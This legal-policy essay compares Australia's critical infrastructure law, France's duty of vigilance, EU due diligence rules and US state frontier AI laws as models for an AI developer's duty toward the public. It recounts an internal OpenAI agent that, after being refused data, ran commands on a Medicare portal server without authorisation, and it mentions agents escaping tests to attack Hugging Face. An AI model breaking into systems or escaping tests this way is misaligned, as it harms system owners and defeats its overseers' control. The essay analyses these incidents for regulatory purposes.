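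Investors have a much lighter burden than operators. A direct interest holder must disclose who it is, which country it comes from, what it owns and how it can influence the asset. It must also disclose whether anyone it has appointed to the governing body can directly access the asset's control systems, but it doesn't have to make the asset any safer. The register of these disclosures is secret, so officials can use it to find out who owns or can influence a port, but people who live near the port can't.

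The operator's core duty is the risk management programme, which has applied since 17 February 2023, according to Office of Impact Analysis records. The operator must identify every hazard that poses a material risk to the asset, then remove or reduce the risk "so far as it is reasonably practicable". If a deficiency in the programme endangers national security or the country's stability, the government can order the operator to fix it, but must allow at least 14 days.

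The board must report each year whether the programme is up to date and how well it worked against any hazard that seriously affected the asset. The government cannot use the report as evidence when it sues the operator for a penalty under the Act. Operators are also not liable for damages over incident reports they make in good faith. These protections address a problem with California's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the state cites the company's own disclosures against it. A board has less reason to hide a failure if the government cannot use its report to seek a penalty.

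The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 places more responsibility on the people who run a company than the Australian Act does. Article 21 requires companies in important sectors to take proportionate measures against risks to their networks and information systems, including incident plans, backups and supplier checks. Article 20 requires each company's management body to approve and oversee those measures, and its members must take training in cyber security. Member states must also ensure that management bodies can be held liable if the company breaks Article 21. An Australian board has to approve a report about the programme, but the company pays the penalty if it fails to submit one. The directive therefore gives individual directors a stronger reason to read what they approve. Unlike the Australian Act, it has no separate duties for investors who own a tenth of the business.

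### When the government can step in

The government's mildest power is to demand information. The Secretary, the senior official at the Department of Home Affairs, can require an operator or a direct interest holder to hand over documents that may help the government use its powers under the Act. The Secretary must first consider what it would cost to comply. Refusing can lead to a penalty of 150 units. People must answer even if the answer might incriminate them, but prosecutors generally cannot use it against them.

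The minister can go further and direct an operator or investor to do something, or stop doing it, if there is a risk to security. For example, the minister could make a foreign investor give up its access to a power grid's controls. The minister can issue a direction only after trying to negotiate in good faith, and only if no other regulatory system could remove the risk and the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, has issued an adverse assessment of the company. The company normally gets 28 days to respond to a proposed direction. Disobeying the final direction carries a penalty of 250 penalty units.

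The government has stronger powers for serious incidents that no existing regulatory system can deal with effectively. The incident must affect a critical asset. It must also either relate to a declared national emergency or create a material risk of serious harm to Australia's defence, national security, or social or economic stability. The minister can then authorise the Secretary to demand information or give an "action direction", an order to take or avoid a specific step. An action direction is available only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and the order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. Someone who disobeys it can go to prison for two years, unless they took all reasonable steps to comply.

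The government can also send in the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), its cyber and electronic intelligence agency. ASD can enter business premises, change or delete programs and data, and disconnect computers. This is a full step-in power, because the state itself operates part of a private asset. The government can use it only for cyber incidents, only when an action direction would not work, and only if the prime minister and the defence minister both agree.

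Several safeguards apply to action directions and interventions:

- The minister must decide personally, and an authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another.
- The company gets 24 hours to comment on a draft, unless the delay would defeat the purpose.
- The official who oversees the intelligence agencies receives a copy within 48 hours, and a parliamentary committee later receives a report.
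- ASD may not use force against people or attack whoever caused the incident.

The Australian government does not need a judge's approval before acting. Under Anthropic's draft bill for AI in the United States, officials would have to persuade a federal judge before they could stop a model. Australia's process is faster, which could matter when hundreds of agents are attacking a network at once, but it relies on ministers to judge whether the danger is real.

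The government is not publicly known to have used its power to send in ASD. It might have done so secretly, however, because even the fact that a minister has given an authorisation can be protected information under the Act, and disclosing protected information without permission is an offence.

### A law with weak enforcement

The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) is the latest official assessment of the Act. Jill Slay received 50 written submissions, surveyed 89 people and held discussions with more than 600. She found that the Act had made boards more aware of their infrastructure's weaknesses and improved incident reporting. But she concluded that the Act was too complex, overlapped with other regulations and needed a major rewrite.

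Slay criticised enforcement most strongly, although one passage of her report credits Australia with "active enforcement". Some companies complained that they were paying to comply while their competitors were not. According to iTnews' *Australia's critical infrastructure security laws "toothless"*, the review found that companies treated penalties as a "cost of doing business". Slay recommended replacing the "light touch" approach with penalties that the government actually imposes. She also noted that boards commonly vouch for their own risk programmes, and suggested having a qualified outsider check them.

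Slay also observed that most of the people she consulted who were deeply involved in compliance "lack emotional connection to defending and protecting Australia". Surveys measure such feelings poorly, but the observation suggests that a company can complete every form without thinking much about the people the law protects. A duty toward humanity would carry the same risk.

The review became public on 25 March 2026, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Independent review of the SOCI Act* (2026). The department accepted all six recommendations "in principle", Mondaq reports. White & Case's *Review of the SOCI Act* (2026) states that a first set of reforms took effect in June and that consultation on a second set closed on 31 July.

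### Does the Act already cover AI?

The Act has no category for AI systems, but it covers some of the data centres they run on. A data centre is critical if its owner or operator knowingly uses it wholly or primarily to store or process "business critical data" for a government body or the operator of another critical asset. Such data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. An Australian data centre that mainly runs AI models on hospital records could therefore qualify, but one where a company trains its own models would not, because the company is not storing or processing data for such a customer.

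A bank that runs a model on its own machines may also have duties. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) treats a data storage system that holds business critical data as part of the critical asset it supports if the asset's operator owns or runs the system and a hazard to the system could affect the asset. The bank would then have to include the model's computers in its risk programme, but the laboratory that trained the model would have no duties.

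The Act also excludes assets outside Australia, apart from certain satellites. If an Australian hospital depends on a model that runs in Texas, the hospital must manage the risk of losing it, but the model's owner has no corresponding duty.

In an emergency, the government may be able to use action directions against an AI company. These directions can also cover the much wider class of assets related to any of the eleven sectors, and a computer program counts as an asset. The data sector includes commercial services that process data by computer, which plausibly describes a chatbot. If an AI agent were disrupting the power grid and its developer refused to stop it, the minister could perhaps order the developer to shut it down. No court is known to have tested this reading, and Australia would struggle to enforce the order against a company whose staff and computers were abroad.

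Several people have proposed adding AI to the Act. Nicholls, in *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*, considers it a critical gap that the Act does not explicitly cover AI services, and Slay reports broad support for including them. White & Case list this extension among Slay's conclusions, but she formally recommends only that the department examine how AI affects the Act. The Department of Home Affairs promises to "modernise and refine sector and asset coverage" in its *Consultation on proposed amendments* (2026), which does not mention AI.

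The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD 2025) opposed any extension of the regime for the time being, arguing that it was fairly new and that amendments had already made it broader and more complex. That position was reasonable in December 2025, but six months later an AI agent broke into an Australian government computer.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small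 test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day. The prime minister's office and the National Office of Cyber Security learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

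The Act probably gave Services Australia no duties for the portal. It excludes assets that the federal government owns unless the minister has specifically included them, and the minister could have included the portal privately. If the Act had applied, the agency would have had 72 hours to report the breach after learning of it. Its staff opened the email on Friday 11 September and began checking the claim on Monday 14 September, so the deadline would have fallen between 14 September and a few days later, depending on when the agency legally knew of the breach. Reports normally go to ASD, but it is unclear when ASD learned of this breach.

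OpenAI had no duty under the Act either, since it neither operated the portal nor had an interest in it. It took at least 29 days to pass on what it knew, while the Act would have given a private operator 72 hours. A reporting duty on the operator would not have helped much, because the deadline runs from when the operator learns of an incident, and Services Australia learned of this one from OpenAI, whose agent had caused it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might otherwise never have been discovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

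The step-in powers would not have helped, even if the portal had been a critical asset. A minor breach would not have met the threshold, and by the time ministers heard about it, the agent had been gone for nearly three months. ASD could have disconnected the portal but could not have attacked OpenAI's systems to stop the agent.

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology and that Sam Altman had declined to attend. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but accepted that it should have given a partial warning sooner. He also recommended that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, but it would leave the public paying for defences against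 AI companies' agents, which California objects to in its lawsuit.

OpenAI told the committee it would support mandatory reporting, which the government was considering. Kwon said the company now monitored its models in real time during tests and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. That is quicker than the 72 hours the Act allows for most incidents, but OpenAI was following its own policy, which it could change.

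The government was also considering whether the hack had broken existing laws, and it plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. A duty on whoever controls the model would cover a similar case, but adding "AI services" to the critical infrastructure law might not, because the agent that entered the portal was an internal one that OpenAI was not selling.

### Protecting the asset or protecting other people

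The Act requires operators to guard against hazards that could affect an asset's availability, integrity or reliability, or the confidentiality of its information. The purpose is to protect the public, but only from the consequences of an asset failing or leaking secrets. An ownership duty for AI would mainly protect people from a system that is working well enough to hurt them. Suppose Parliament left the Act's wording unchanged and listed OpenAI's models as critical assets:

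| Event | Effect on the model or its systems | Would the operator have to guard against it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Loss of confidentiality | Yes |
| A power failure stops the model | Loss of availability | Yes |
| Agents take over the company's internal systems | Loss of integrity | Yes |
| Agents escape a test and attack another company | None, if the model keeps working | Probably not |
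| A customer uses the model to design a virus | None | No |

Slay's review has the same focus. The AI risks she lists are corrupted training data, dependence on foreign AI services and attacks that use AI. All of them could damage Australian infrastructure, and she proposes protecting that infrastructure better.

The two kinds of duty overlap on theft. A law that made laboratories guard their weights would protect their property and also keep dangerous models away from criminals, so the Australian approach could be adopted for that purpose with few changes. But a laboratory already has a commercial reason to prevent theft and breakdowns, and much less reason to prevent harm to strangers, especially if prevention delays a new model. If companies treat penalties as a cost of doing business even when the law requires them to protect their own assets, a duty to protect strangers would need much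 stronger penalties.

The Act's rules for certain telecommunications networks come closest to such a duty. The operator must maintain "competent supervision of, and effective control over" the network, and breaking the wider duty to protect it carries a penalty of up to 1,500 units, or about A$2.5 million for a company. Those rules, too, protect the network and the messages it carries. But if OpenAI had been under the same requirement, it would have had trouble explaining why no one stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face from coordinating.

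## France's duty of vigilance: making parent companies answer for serious harm

Since 2017, French law has required the country's largest companies to guard against serious harm to other people, including harm done by companies they control. A French parent company has to examine what its whole group does to workers, neighbours and the environment, whereas an Australian operator mainly has to protect its own asset. The French duty weakens limited liability, one of the firmest rules of company law.

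### Limited liability and two ways around it

A company is a legal person with its own debts. If it injures someone, the victim can claim the company's assets, but the shareholders normally lose no more than the value of their shares. The same rule protects a parent company that holds shares in a subsidiary. Suppose a laboratory with €2 billion in assets causes €50 billion of damage. The victims can recover at most the €2 billion plus any insurance, even if the laboratory's parent company is worth €1 trillion.

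Limited liability lets people invest in a business without having to watch over it. A bank that lends to the company can protect itself by charging more interest or asking the parent for a guarantee, but a stranger the company injures has no chance to bargain beforehand. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, two American law professors, therefore proposed in 1991 that each shareholder should pay for a company's wrongs to strangers in proportion to the shares they hold, but legislatures have not taken up the idea.

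Courts can pierce the corporate veil, as Missouri's original bill would have let them do for AI, but they rarely do. A parent company can more easily become liable for its own actions.

In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the US government wanted a parent company to help pay to clean up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had owned. The Supreme Court held that owning the subsidiary and supervising its finances did not make the parent liable. The parent would be liable if it had run the plant itself, which meant taking part in operations "specifically related to pollution", such as waste disposal. The court sent the case back for a judge to examine the role of one man, who worked only for the parent and had helped decide how the plant dealt with its toxic risks.

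Vedanta v. Lungowe (2019) concerned some 1,800 Zambian villagers who said that a copper mine had poisoned their water. They sued the mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, in London. The UK Supreme Court let the case continue because Vedanta had arguably taken on a duty of care towards the villagers. It had published environmental standards for the whole group and said that it trained staff and checked compliance. The judges added that a parent that claimed to supervise its subsidiaries might be liable even if it had failed to do so. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether it had breached any duty.

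Several leading AI laboratories belong to larger groups (Alphabet owns Google DeepMind), and others depend on a few big investors. Under Bestfoods, a parent that only appointed a laboratory's directors and approved its budget would normally not be liable for harm the laboratory caused, but it might be liable if its own head of safety told the laboratory to restart a dangerous test. Under Vedanta, a parent that published a safety policy for all its laboratories and promised to enforce it would also take on some risk of liability.

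Both cases thus give a cautious parent company a reason to stay out of safety decisions. A parent that never asks what its laboratory is testing has a better defence than one that asks and gives bad advice. The French law removes much of this advantage, because a parent with control owes the duty whether or not it uses that control.

### What the law requires

French legislators often cited the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh where workshops sewed clothes for international brands. More than a thousand people died. The brands did not own the workshops, so the eventual law covers suppliers as well as subsidiaries.

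*LOI no 2017-399 du 27 mars 2017 relative au devoir de vigilance* (Journal officiel, 2017) applies to a company with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide at the end of two consecutive financial years. Both figures include its subsidiaries' employees. A subsidiary large enough to qualify separately does not need its own vigilance plan if its parent's plan covers it.

Headcount is a reasonable way to decide which clothing brands a law should cover, but a poor way to decide which AI companies it should cover. A laboratory can train a frontier model with far fewer than 5,000 people, and it may need even fewer as its systems take over more of the work. An AI law that copied the French threshold could therefore miss the laboratory while covering a supermarket chain.

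Each company must adopt and carry out a vigilance plan with reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, people's health and safety, and the environment. The plan must cover the company's own activities, those of the companies it controls, and those of subcontractors and suppliers with whom it has an established commercial relationship, as far as their work relates to that relationship.

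Under the duty of vigilance law, a company controls another if it holds most of the votes, has appointed most of the board for two years running, or has a contractual right to dominate it. The OpenAI Foundation would probably meet such a test because it can appoint directors. A fund that owns 30% of a laboratory's parent usually would not, although in Australia a 10% interest in an asset is enough to trigger reporting duties.

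The plan has five parts:

1. a map of the risks that identifies, analyses and ranks them;
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers;
3. suitable action to reduce risks or prevent serious harm;
4. a system for receiving warnings, which the company must draw up together with its trade unions;
5. a way of monitoring the measures and judging whether they work.

The company must publish the plan every year, with a report on how the company has carried it out. No public agency approves the plan. Enforcement starts when someone who thinks the company is breaking the law sends it a formal notice. If the company has not complied within three months, anyone with a sufficient legal interest can ask a court to order it to comply, and the court can add a penalty payment for each day of delay. Since the end of 2021, only the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris has heard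 these cases at first instance.

Victims can also claim damages under the ordinary French rules on fault. A company that breaches its duty must compensate for the harm that compliance would have prevented. Suppose a company's AI subsidiary leaves its agents unmonitored during a test and they shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to show that the parent failed to plan for such an event or to carry out its plan, and that proper vigilance would have prevented the shutdown. If the agents would have escaped even a well-monitored test, the hospital would get nothing from the parent under this law. The parent is responsible for its own lack of vigilance and does not automatically take on its subsidiary's liabilities.

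### A duty too vague to punish

Parliament had also wanted to fine companies up to €10 million for breaking the law, or up to €30 million where the breach had caused harm, according to the legal think tank Le Club des juristes (2017). France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines on 23 March 2017, four days before the law was enacted.

The Council struck down the fine because the law did not define the offence clearly enough to punish anyone for it. That requirement comes from Article 8 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen, and the Council applied it even though Parliament had called the fine a civil one. CREDA (2017), a business law research centre, lists "reasonable vigilance measures" and "human rights" among the phrases that were too imprecise. *Devoir de vigilance des groupes de sociétés* (2017), a briefing by the law firm HFW, adds "suitable action"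 to reduce risks, the third part of every plan. The range of companies and activities that a plan had to cover made the problem worse.

But the Council left the rest of the law in place. Companies still had to write plans, judges could still order them to comply, and victims could still claim damages. The government's own summary, France Diplomatie's *Law on the duty of vigilance*, treats all the law's requirements as intact apart from the fine.

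A duty worded as "do not harm humanity" would almost certainly fail the same test. "Human rights" at least refers to a body of treaties and judgments, while nobody has a comparable list of the ways to harm humanity. The decision does not mean that such a duty would be void, however, and a French court could still base orders or damages on it. American courts draw a roughly similar line, tolerating more vagueness in civil rules than in criminal ones.

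A legislature could still punish an owner in two ways without violating the principle. It could fine the owner for breaking precise duties that support the broad one, such as a duty to publish a plan by a certain date. It could also let a judge turn the broad duty into a specific order, such as "monitor every agent during testing", and penalize the owner for disobeying. The French law still allows this second method through its daily penalties. The weakness of this method is that the owner pays no penalty for what it did before the order.

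### What claimants have won

Early claimants often lost before a judge looked at the company's plan. By March 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *The first French court rulings on the duty of vigilance* (2024), judges had rejected actions against TotalEnergies and the former Suez group because the claimants had not given proper formal notice. The energy company EDF and its opponents had gone to mediation in a dispute over a wind farm in Mexico and the rights of Indigenous people there. Courts ruled against the companies in three later cases.

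| Company and date | What the claimants obtained | What they did not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| La Poste, 2023, upheld in 2025 | Orders to improve four parts of the plan; €10,000 in legal costs | A list of suppliers; specific measures against undeclared work and harassment; daily penalties |
| Yves Rocher, March 2026 | The first damages under the law, in small amounts | Damages for most of the former employees |
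| TotalEnergies, June 2026 | An order to add customers' emissions to the plan; €100,000 in legal costs | An emissions target; daily penalties |

The union Sud PTT's case against La Poste, the French postal company, grew out of a dispute over undocumented workers in the group's subsidiaries (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *La Poste lawsuit (re undocumented workers in subsidiaries, France)*). The appeal judgment, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025), shows how closely judges will read a plan. La Poste had described many of its risks as "controlled" or "minor" without ranking them by severity, and had counted its existing safeguards before stating how serious each risk was. Its risk map listed child labour and forced labour at its suppliers but left out illegal employment, which the court considered a prominent risk. The company had also shown its unions slides about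 the warning system, but this did not count as drawing it up with them.

The court upheld all four orders, though La Poste called the ruling a "partial confirmation" in a press statement (La Poste, 2025). More convincingly, the company said it had already carried out some of them. The dispute concerned a plan published in March 2022, so the appeal judges were correcting a document more than three years old.

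The court of first instance rejected the union's main demands that La Poste adopt particular measures against undeclared work and end its contracts with subcontractors that used it. La Poste had to describe the problem properly, but the workers won nothing directly.

Workers did a little better against the parent company of cosmetics group Yves Rocher. In 2018 its Turkish subsidiary, Kosan Kozmetik, dismissed 132 unionized employees, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026). Eighty-one former employees sued in Paris, along with their union and two French campaign groups. On 12 March 2026 the court found that the parent had failed in its duty and awarded "very limited compensation". Most of the employees got none because they had signed a settlement with the subsidiary in 2019, according to the women's rights network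 Marche Mondiale (2026).

Gibson Dunn (2026), another law firm, describes this as the first time a French company has had to pay under the law for harm done by a foreign subsidiary. The decision was open to appeal. It matters because people in Turkey obtained damages from a parent company in France without having to show that it had run the factory. But the settlement shows how a subsidiary can cheaply reduce its parent's liability by paying victims before they learn they might have a claim against the parent.

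### Oil that customers burn

The case against TotalEnergies is the most useful one for AI because it concerns whether a company must guard against harm its customers do with its products. Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes: Scope 1 covers emissions from their own equipment, Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity they buy, and Scope 3 covers other emissions that result from their business, including those from customers using their products. TotalEnergies' plan dealt only with emissions from its own operations, which came to 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while its Scope 3 emissions came to 342 million tonnes.

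TotalEnergies argued that the larger figure came from its customers' activities, which it did not control. It also argued that climate change has too many causes to count as a risk created by any one company. The public prosecutor, who joined the case, agreed that the law did not cover climate change.

The court disagreed on 25 June 2026. In its judgment, *Jugement rendu le 25 Juin 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris reasoned that a company extracts oil to sell it, and that someone will inevitably burn it wherever and whenever it is sold. TotalEnergies could also influence its customers' emissions by choosing what to invest in and which kinds of energy to sell, as it had acknowledged. The emissions therefore resulted from its own activities. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) warns companies that the judges relied on TotalEnergies' own disclosures, much as California's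 lawyers have done with OpenAI's.

An AI company could distinguish itself on one of these grounds because the harm is not inevitable. Nearly every barrel of oil ends up burned, while very few of a chatbot's users want to design a virus. The company could not easily distinguish itself on the other ground, influence over customers, because a laboratory that runs its model on its own servers has much more influence than an oil company does. It can see what customers ask for, refuse to answer and close their accounts. If it publishes the weights, it gives up that influence, but it still chooses whether to publish, as an oil company chooses whether to drill. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *TotalEnergies* (2026) suggests that the ruling could reach any company whose customers cause significant emissions with its products. No court has taken the further step of extending it from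 emissions to misuse.

Agents that escape from a test would be a simpler case. The laboratory runs the test itself, with no customer involved, so a French parent company would have to include the danger of escape in its risk map if an escape threatened serious harm to people.

The claimants also wanted TotalEnergies to cut production on a fixed timetable and stop developing new oil and gas fields, with a penalty of 0.01% of its annual revenue for each day of delay, or roughly €20 million a day based on its recent revenue. The court said the law leaves the choice of measures to the company. Judges can check that the measures are concrete, consistent and suited to the risks, and that the company carries them out, but they cannot set a target for the company. The duty is one of means, so a company that takes reasonable precautions has complied even if the harm still happens.

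The court ordered TotalEnergies to complete its plan within six months. The company has appealed, but the order applies in the meantime. The next hearing is on 21 January 2027, according to a summary of the ruling, Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026). Inside Climate News' *French Oil Major Failed to Fulfill 'Vigilance' Duty on Climate* reports that the claimants hope the court will then order specific measures, such as lower emissions. That seems optimistic under the vigilance law, given what the judges have already said about their powers. The claimants have a better chance with a second claim, which the court has postponed. It rests on Article 1252 of the Civil Code, which lets a judge prescribe "reasonable measures" to prevent or stop ecological damage.

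The case also shows the limits of a right to sue that is nominally open to anyone with an interest. The claimants sent their formal notice in June 2019 and waited seven years for the judgment. During that time, an appeal court removed thirteen local and regional bodies for lack of a sufficient interest, leaving four associations and the city of Paris. If a French town cannot always sue over climate change, an ordinary person might struggle to sue over a risk to humanity. Associations whose statutes commit them to protecting the public could be better placed to bring such a case.

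Companies learned only in 2026 that the 2017 law covered the climate. The judges based their interpretation of "environment" on parliamentary debates and on United Nations and OECD guidelines for multinational companies. A broad duty can therefore come to cover dangers that its drafters never listed, which would be valuable for AI. It would also have been unfair to fine TotalEnergies for failing to predict the ruling, which supports the Constitutional Council's decision.

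### What remains of the European directive

In 2024 the European Union adopted its own version of the duty, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It would have applied to European companies with more than 1,000 employees and worldwide revenue above €450 million. Its common rule on civil liability would have let a victim in any member state claim damages from a company that intentionally or carelessly failed to prevent harm.

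After complaints from business about the cost, the EU narrowed the directive in an amendment adopted in early 2026:

| | 2024 version | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| European companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in revenue |
| Companies from outside the EU | Over €450 million in revenue within the EU | Over €1.5 billion in revenue within the EU |
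| Civil liability | A common EU rule | Left to each member state |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide revenue | 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Climate transition plan | Compulsory | Dropped |

Companies must comply with the directive from July 2029. A victim's chance of compensation will then depend heavily on which country's law applies. French law already has a liability rule, but a victim elsewhere may have to rely on general rules that were not written with parent companies in mind. The directive still requires each state to have an authority that can investigate and fine companies, which France has so far lacked.

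The fines are possible partly because the directive defines harm more precisely than the French law does, using an annex of specific rights, prohibitions and treaties. This list gives companies fair warning, but it leaves out harms its drafters did not foresee. An AI agent that read patients' records would probably interfere with the right to privacy, which is on the list. Stealing the answers to a test from Hugging Face would be harder to fit.

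For AI, the most promising part of the directive is its revenue test for foreign companies. An American laboratory that earned more than €1.5 billion in the EU would be covered regardless of how many people it employed. The duty would apply to its own operations, including tests. But among those who handle a company's products after it makes them, the directive covers only business partners that distribute, transport or store them, so it would not require the laboratory to guard against what users do with a model.

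### Vigilance and AI so far

No known claim under the French law has concerned an AI system. It is harder to tell whether any company's plan covers one, because probably more than two hundred companies have to publish plans and France keeps no official list of those companies. A telecommunications group or a bank might well mention biased software among its risks to human rights, but that would not amount to treating a model as a danger to the public at large.

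The law does not exclude AI, since it lists the harms it covers without specifying the technology that causes them. If a covered group released an AI agent onto a hospital's network, the hospital could rely on the current law. The more likely gap is in which companies the law covers. Mistral, the best-known French developer of AI models, is far below the threshold of 5,000 employees, and the largest American laboratories have no French parent company to sue.

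## Frontier AI laws and the strict liability bill: counting harm to humanity

France's duty of vigilance law lost its fines because it described the duty too vaguely. California, New York and Illinois have made AI companies' duties more precise by using numerical thresholds. Their laws treat a danger from an AI model as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. These laws penalize companies for failing to plan, publish and report. A model bill from July 2026 would instead make developers pay for the harm itself, even if they had been careful.

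### What the states count

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), size alone does not make a risk catastrophic. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
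- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a model gave slightly wrong medical advice to millions of people, the risk would not count as catastrophic under SB 53, no matter how many died.

Deaths and serious injuries count toward one total, so an incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would qualify. The threshold fell from more than 100 people in an early committee analysis for the California State Assembly to more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. Neither number comes from a theory of what it means to harm humanity, and a bad train crash can hurt more than 50 people. The lower threshold makes more sense as a way to identify dangers that could become much larger, since a model that could help kill 50 people with a virus could perhaps help kill millions.

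The threshold also has a limited effect, because it mainly determines what a company has to plan for. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Ignoring the framework violates SB 53 whether or not anyone is hurt, but a developer that followed it and reported everything on time would not have broken the law even if its model killed 1,000 people. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

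New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was close to a plain ownership duty. But the governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the old text with California's template, which contains no such ban.

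New York also requires a large developer to tell the state who owns 5% or more of it, and to file again whenever ownership of the model changes hands. Once the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer has to name only holders of 50% or more. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about 26% of OpenAI, would be named now but not after the company went public, even though it would still appoint the directors. Anthropic's trust would never be named. Australia's test of influence would cover both. New York's officials would learn of a sale but, unlike the nuclear regulator, could not block it.

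Illinois copied these disclosure rules in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and added a yearly independent audit from 2028. California's legislature considered audits from 2030 but left them out of the final law. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows the law's framework and transparency rules, which is easier than checking whether its models are safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model for state regulation.

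### Europe's definition and the model bill

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold for harm. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Sayssa, 2025, *Systemic risk*). That is a tenth of the American figure.

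The European threshold for reporting is also far lower, since a single death can make an incident "serious" under the Act. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most critical incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

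The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) as a model bill for any state legislature to adopt.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Deaths | Injuries | Money | Period counted | Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whoever trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Over 50, including serious injuries | In the same total | Over $1 billion | One incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
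| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | One incident | As in California, plus disclosure of owners | Attorney general; state office for disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (framework and audit from January 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | One incident | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Attorney general; state agency for disclosure | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
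| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No number | No number | No number | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Model bill | Developers over 10²⁶ operations, and affiliates that manage their AI work | 100 or more | 500 or more | Over $1 billion | One event or 12 months; 12 months for money | Pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault | Victims and attorney general | No cap on damages; $5 million per violation in civil penalties |

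### How the model bill would work

The bill classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused. The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims could not realistically prove negligence, because the evidence about design and safety choices stays inside the laboratory. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

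A fourth kind of catastrophe, which has no numerical threshold, is a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would have a "debilitating impact" on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. This may be the easiest kind to reach, since an attack on one large power grid could qualify without killing anyone. It also carries the heaviest sanction, because the $5 million limit on each civil penalty does not apply.

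The 12-month count is the bill's main improvement on the state laws. Suppose a developer's models cause nine deaths a month through bad advice. No single incident comes near 50 deaths, but the total over a year is 108, which is enough for strict liability. The count covers all of a developer's models together, so the developer could not stay under the threshold by dividing users among several models.

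But with a count of this kind, a single death can change the liability rule for every family. If the models caused 99 deaths in a year, the families would have to prove negligence or a defect under ordinary law, but one more death within the 12 months would let all 100 families claim without proving fault. The count also leaves out lives saved. A medical model that prevented 10,000 deaths and caused 120 would have caused a catastrophe under the bill, and its developer might be better off financially withdrawing it.

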